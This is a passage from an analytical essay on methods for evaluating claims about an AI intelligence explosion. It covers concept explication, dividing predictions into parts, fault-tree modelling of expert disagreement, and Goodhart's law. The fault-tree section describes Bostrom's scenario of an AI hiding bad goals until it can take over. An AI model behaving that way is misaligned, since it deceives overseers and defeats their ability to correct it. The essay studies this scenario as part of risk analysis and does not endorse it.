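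He also compares a self-improving system to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, which feeds back until only noise is left. He argues that many copies of one model lack the variety that the process would need. This objection is weaker because it applies only to closed loops of the kind Zenil studied. The better evidence is the trial in which agents worked on unpublished research questions and didn't respond to feedback or start again when an approach had clearly failed. But those agents worked alone, and an AI assistant could double a laboratory's speed even if it couldn't run the laboratory.

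Salvaggio points out that Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the report and was about to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. People who share his suspicion will revise their views less after reading the report, and more measurements of the same kind from the company would not help much. Patel's forecast is easier to check. If the best AI researchers still reject the work of unaided AI systems in the spring of 2027, he will have been wrong about the first step.

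## Methods for joining conceptual and empirical work

Salvaggio and METR largely accept the same measurement but expect different things to follow from it. In many disputes about an intelligence explosion, people use one word for different things or weigh the same evidence differently, so new data alone won't produce agreement. Philosophers, forecasting researchers and risk analysts have each developed methods for part of this problem. Together, these methods form a four-step procedure: define the terms, divide the prediction into parts, model the disagreement about each part, and say in advance which evidence would change each probability.

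### Defining the terms

In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described "explication" as the "transformation of an inexact, prescientific concept" into a new, exact one (quoted in De Benedetto, 2023).

Astronomers combined empirical and conceptual work when they defined "planet". As Pinder (2018) explains in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, they discovered Eris, an object more massive than Pluto, but could not say whether it was the tenth planet because the word had no accepted definition. Observation could not settle what "planet" should mean, so they wrote a definition, which excluded both Eris and Pluto.

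The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, lists four criteria for a good replacement of an inexact concept with an exact one, each of which is a matter of degree. The table below applies them to Carnap's example, replacing "warmer" with temperature, and to replacing "self-sustaining acceleration" with the condition that the product of the elasticities around the feedback loop is above one.

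| Criterion | Temperature | Product around the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the old concept | Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature | Above one, each improvement leads to a larger one |
| Exactness | Thermometers fix how to use it | Each elasticity is a ratio of two percentages |
| Fruitfulness | It appears in laws about gases | It links research data to growth models |
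| Simplicity | The rules for using it are simple | It is a single number |

Similarity does not have to be complete. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish because the new classification was more useful, although it went against common usage.

Multiplying the effects around the loop also avoids one conceptual dispute, because the product does not depend on the scale used to measure capability. At the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, the effect of efficiency on capability is 6.5 and the effect of capability on research effort is about 0.15. Squaring every capability score would change these figures to 13 and 0.077, but their product would still be one. The choice of scale therefore does not affect whether the loop sustains itself, though it still affects whether the resulting machines count as far above the human level.

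"More intelligent" is harder to replace. Luuk proposes giving two systems the same stored knowledge and computing budget, asking each for a fixed number of ideas, and testing them. The more intelligent system in that field is the one whose ideas pass more often over many tasks, with extra weight for the ideas it ranks highest. Like Chalmers's behavioural measure, this test leaves out consciousness. It also separates intelligence from knowledge.

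Luuk uses this approach to derive a limit on how much choosing better ideas can speed up research. Suppose one system always tests the best idea available, while another does so a tenth of the time and otherwise chooses at random. If a tenth of the ideas are good, the first system finds good ones 5.3 times as fast. Its advantage never exceeds tenfold, however rare good ideas become. But the limit assumes that both systems take equally long to test an idea, so it wouldn't apply to a system that also ran its experiments faster.

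Floridi, who finds "true AI" implausible, developed a related method in the philosophy of information. His "levels of abstraction" are sets of observables, meaning the features of a system that we choose to record and the values they can take. An estate agent records a house's price and location, while a fire inspector records its exits and building materials. They can disagree about whether it is a good house without contradicting each other. Floridi still holds that some levels suit a given purpose better than others.

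For recursive self-improvement, we could choose observables for a single model or a whole laboratory, including its staff, chips and coding agents. This choice affects whether a laboratory passes Zhang and colleagues' threshold. We can use Carnap's method to make a term exact, and Floridi's method requires us to specify which system we are applying it to.

### Dividing the prediction into parts

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, first classify a prediction by type. Some predictions give a date or an outcome. Others are scenarios, which describe what will follow if certain conditions hold, and the conditional claim about an intelligence explosion is one of these. Plans are claims that a course of action will achieve its goal. The remaining type covers general claims about AI, such as the claim that it is impossible.

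They then ask what supports the prediction. The examples below, which come from the debate about an explosion, show their six methods.

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Causal model | The equation for returns to research |
| Non-causal model, which extends a trend | Extrapolating METR's time horizons |
| Outside view | Treating AI as the next of Hanson's growth modes |
| Philosophical argument | Chalmers's premises |
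| Expert judgement | The AI Impacts surveys |
| Non-expert judgement | Hawking's warning about full AI |

Many predictions combine several methods. For example, Tadepalli's estimate comes from a causal model, but he used his own judgement to weight each source of data.

Armstrong and colleagues think that even a purely philosophical argument, or the intuition behind it, often contains a testable prediction. Their hardest case is John Searle's "Chinese room". Searle imagines answering messages in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. He concludes that a computer running a program would not understand anything either, however well it behaved, so no test of behaviour could refute him.

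Armstrong and colleagues draw three predictions from the intuitions surrounding Searle's argument: that philosophical work on understanding may help people design better AI, that the symbol-based programs of Searle's time would fail, and that a project using brain-like parts would be more likely to succeed than one copying only what the mind does. In 2014 they judged the first two correct and thought it too early to judge the third.

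The prediction about brain-like parts shows the difficulty with this approach. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain but run on ordinary chips. Whether they count as brain-like depends on the definition, which we would have to settle before checking the prediction. Searle could also reject the prediction, since his argument doesn't imply it. Armstrong and colleagues accept that philosophers may disown the predictions extracted from their work. Testing such a prediction therefore provides useful evidence about how to build AI, but may provide little about the original argument.

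Dividing a prediction also exposes hidden assumptions. The philosopher John Lucas argued that machines cannot match the human mind because any sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system has a true sentence it cannot prove. Armstrong and colleagues find that he assumes a real program would behave like an ideal reasoner that instantly knows everything it could prove. Alexander's theorem about machines that design their successors depends on a similar assumption. Someone who doubts the assumption can reject the conclusion about real machines without finding a mistake in the logic.

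Luuk divides the fear of a sudden catastrophe in the same way. A superintelligent system would have to exist, have or quickly gain the necessary knowledge, and quickly use that knowledge to gain control over the world. It would then have to be capable of causing a catastrophe, and actually cause one. Someone who thinks superintelligence is likely can still doubt that it would gain the knowledge quickly, because that might require physical experiments that take months.

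The history of AI predictions is a reason not to trust any such scheme too much. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference were leading experts with a detailed plan, and they expected significant progress on AI in one summer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, wrote a hostile paper in 1965 predicting that AI would run into trouble with ambiguity and context. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that by any reasonable standard people should have trusted the Dartmouth group more, but Dreyfus was closer to the truth. He also went too far, suggesting that digital computers might be near their limit.

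### Modelling the disagreement

Once a prediction is split into parts, we can ask which parts people disagree about. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) does this for a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. It uses a fault tree, a diagram engineers draw to show which failures would have to combine to cause an accident.

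Bostrom argues that an AI with bad goals might behave well until it was strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks it would reveal its goals before then, because keeping up an elaborate deception is difficult. They also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI safe goals and whether an AI with bad goals might later adopt better ones. Baum and colleagues estimated what each man's arguments imply, then gave each argument a weight.

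| What goes wrong | Chance if Bostrom is right | Chance if Goertzel is right | Weight on Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fail to contain the AI | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 95% | 50% | 90% |

In this model, a catastrophe requires all three failures, so we multiply their probabilities. This gives about 51 per cent for Bostrom, 10 per cent for Goertzel and 25 per cent for the weighted combination. Equal weights give nearly the same result, 26 per cent, because Baum and colleagues give more weight to Goertzel on two points and to Bostrom on the other.

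The table is more useful for comparing the disagreements than for its totals. If Bostrom adopted only Goertzel's view about containment, his total would fall from 51 to 43 per cent. If he adopted only Goertzel's view about giving AI safe goals, it would fall to 23 per cent. Research on safe goals could therefore do more to reduce their disagreement, even though the dispute about AI deception is more dramatic.

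Baum and colleagues set the chance of recursive self-improvement to 100 per cent for convenience, so their model does not apply directly to the dispute about an explosion. They say the true figure is probably much lower, which would lower all the totals. But the method would work equally well for the parts of the conditional claim.

### Saying in advance what would count as evidence

People can reinterpret almost any result after they have seen it. Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to check the predictions for 2009 that Ray Kurzweil had published ten years earlier. The volunteers' assessments were "true" or "weakly true" 42 per cent of the time, which Armstrong and colleagues thought impressive for such specific claims. An assessment that Kurzweil commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions correct. Criteria written in 1999 for judging each prediction would have left less room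 for this difference.

A forecaster should therefore write down in advance what the result would be and how far it would move each probability. The size of the move matters because "confirm" has two meanings, which Carnap distinguished. In one sense, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some high threshold, such as 90 per cent. In the other sense, P(H | E) need only be greater than P(H), the probability of H before the evidence.

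A result that raises the chance of an explosion from 5 to 10 per cent confirms it only in the weaker sense. It is then true both that the evidence supports an explosion and that an explosion is still unlikely. METR's finding of a doubled pace could have this effect on someone who started out very sceptical.

### Potapov's separation of claims from wishes

In *Technological Singularity* (2018), the AI researcher Alexey Potapov tries to separate what we know about a singularity from what people hope or fear. He admits that the idea excites him. He also believes that ordinary computers can support general AI, but he says this may be false and does not rely on it. His main claim is about the pace of evolution in general, so a critic cannot refute it just by arguing that computers will never think.

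To support this claim, Potapov uses the theory of metasystem transitions, which Valentin Turchin published in the 1970s. A metasystem transition happens when a new level of control develops over existing systems. In animals, for example, simple reflexes came first. Learned associations later controlled the reflexes, thought controlled the associations, and culture controlled thought. Potapov adds that systems at each level grow exponentially and the time before the next transition keeps shrinking by a similar factor. He predicts that another transition will probably occur "within a certain time range", after which the complexity of the new system will double in less than half a year.

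That prediction is hard to test because Potapov doesn't define a unit of complexity or give a rule for recognising a transition. He says that the Internet already counts as a metasystem with respect to computers. METR's time horizons have been doubling fast enough to fit the prediction if they measure complexity, but the theory gives no way to tell whether they do. Almost any future with fast-growing technology could fit. The half-year figure also doesn't follow from Turchin's theory, which has no timeline.

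The evidence for the timeline is weak too. Potapov relies on fifteen lists of key events that Kurzweil collected. Armstrong and colleagues test a related law of Kurzweil's by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. An asteroid could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, or the ancient Greeks could have started a small industrial revolution. If such accidents could have moved the dates that much, it is hard to see how a law could determine them.

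Potapov could reply that a law may hold on average even if accidents shift individual dates, just as an insurer can predict the number of house fires without knowing which houses will burn. But insurers have records of thousands of houses, while we have one history with a handful of transitions. He therefore separates the claim about evolution from the claim about AI, but doesn't show that the claim about evolution is well grounded.

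Logan and Braga (2020), who reprinted the paper in *AI and the Singularity*, admit that their collection contains "much wishful thinking". Skeptics are prone to it too. Logan and Braga describe how a scientist noticed a gravitational-wave signal that automated software had rejected, and conclude that AI by itself "will never entirely replace human intelligence", but a single program's mistake cannot support a claim about every future system.

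### One claim through all four steps

The table below applies the procedure to the claim "If AI does most AI research, progress will become self-sustaining within five years." The percentages are invented, with a believer's figure before a sceptic's, and each probability assumes that the parts above it hold.

| Step | Question | Answer | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Which system? | One laboratory, with its models, staff and chips | Definition |
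| Define | What is "most AI research"? | AI leads over half the research work, according to outside raters | Definition |
| Define | What is "self-sustaining"? | With staff and chips fixed, the product around the loop is above one | Definition |
| Define | When do the five years start? | In the first month that AI leads over half the work | Definition |
| Divide | Is the condition met? | Not at Anthropic, where Claude led 26% in August 2026 | Measurement |
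| Divide | Are returns to software research above one? | Published central estimates run from 0.83 to 1.89 | Measurement |
| Divide | Can AI labour make up for a shortage of chips? | Estimated elasticities are 2.58 and −0.10 | Measurement |
| Divide | Do figures from human research apply to AI researchers? | Assumed | Judgement |
| Model | Chance that returns are high enough | 70% and 40% | Judgement |
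| Model | Chance that a shortage of chips does not stop the loop | 70% and 20% | Judgement |
| Model | Chance that it happens in time and nobody prevents it | 80% and 50% | Judgement |
| Test | What counts as a good result? | Teams with twice the AI labour and the same chips make at least 50% more progress | Definition |
| Test | How likely is a good result? | 80% if a shortage of chips would not stop the loop, 20% if it would | Judgement |
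| Test | What was the result? | Nobody has published such a trial | Measurement |

Multiplying the three chances gives 39 per cent for the believer and 4 per cent for the sceptic. Their largest disagreement is about chips, where the believer's figure is 3.5 times the sceptic's, so a trial would be most useful there.

A good result would raise the believer's probability on that point from 70 to 90 per cent and the sceptic's from 20 to 50 per cent. Their probabilities for the whole claim would rise to about 51 and 10 per cent. A bad result would lower those overall probabilities to about 21 and 1 per cent. They would still disagree, partly because they differ about returns to research and partly because they started far apart, but both would have responded to the same evidence as they had agreed beforehand.

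The labels can't be completely separate, because even the published returns depend on a decision about what counts as research effort. Anthropic's 26 per cent only approximates the table's definition, which requires outside raters. Data that settled the growth condition would replace some of the judgements, but no data could supply the definitions.

### Does a new definition change the subject?

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing everyday concepts with scientific ones does not solve philosophical problems. He compared this to offering "a text-book on physiology" to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Everyday concepts serve purposes that scientific concepts do not. If a bath feels warm to one person and cool to another, we can measure its temperature with a thermometer, but we still won't know whether the bath is really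 warm.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap argued that many traditional problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, and that a problem may disappear once we state it exactly because it was never a real one. Stating the question exactly resolves some disputes about an intelligence explosion. Two people may disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun only because one uses Ord's wide definition and the other uses Anthropic's narrow one.

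Replacing the old concept with an exact one doesn't work for every question. Someone who asks whether machines will ever understand the world better than people do is not obviously confused, and a product above one would not answer the question. People can use the exact concept and keep the old one for questions that still need it, which Pinder calls "partial explication". Strawson's objection then applies only to someone who measures the loop and claims to have settled what intelligence is.

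Pinder also shows that Strawson thought a philosopher who corrects a mistake should explain why it seemed right. An exact definition can sometimes help with this. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is tempting because "better" covers gains of every size, including gains that keep shrinking. Asking how large each gain is lets us see both the mistake and why it was easy to make.

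### False precision and correlated errors

A total such as 39 per cent looks more exact than the guesses behind it. Baum and colleagues say they made some of their estimates mainly for illustration, and that these could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. It would help to give ranges instead of single figures, and to check whether the conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the inputs.

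Multiplying probabilities can also hide correlated errors. In the 2017 model, weighting Bostrom and Goertzel equally gives a 26 per cent chance of catastrophe if who is right on one point is independent of who is right on the next. But one of them may understand AI better and be right on every point. If each is equally likely to be that person, the chance is the average of 51 and 10 per cent, or about 31 per cent. The two results differ only because they assume different relationships between the errors.

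We can reduce this problem by estimating each part assuming the earlier parts are true, as in the worked table, and by combining whole positions instead of separate answers. But one mistaken belief, such as too much faith in benchmarks, could still distort every estimate.

A sceptic can make almost any claim look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, since ten steps that each have a 90 per cent chance have a combined chance of only 35 per cent. Some divisions also leave out other routes to the same outcome, such as AI that improves chip production, so a low probability for one route does not imply a low probability for an explosion by any route. These are reasons to use the procedure to find disagreements and choose experiments, and to trust the final number less.

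### When a measure becomes a target

Economists call the last problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. A measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. If a government paid hospitals for short waiting lists, some hospitals might make it harder to join them.

The share of research led by AI has the same problem. A company that wanted to impress investors could count more projects as led by AI, while one that wanted to avoid a legal limit could have an employee formally approve each step. Capability scores also have this problem when developers train models on tasks similar to those in the test.

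Outside raters could check a random sample of projects, and testers could keep their tasks secret and replace them regularly. But new tasks make scores harder to compare with those from earlier years, which is a serious problem for judging whether progress is speeding up. Testers could keep a few old tasks secret for years to link the old and new scores, as long as no developer trains on them.
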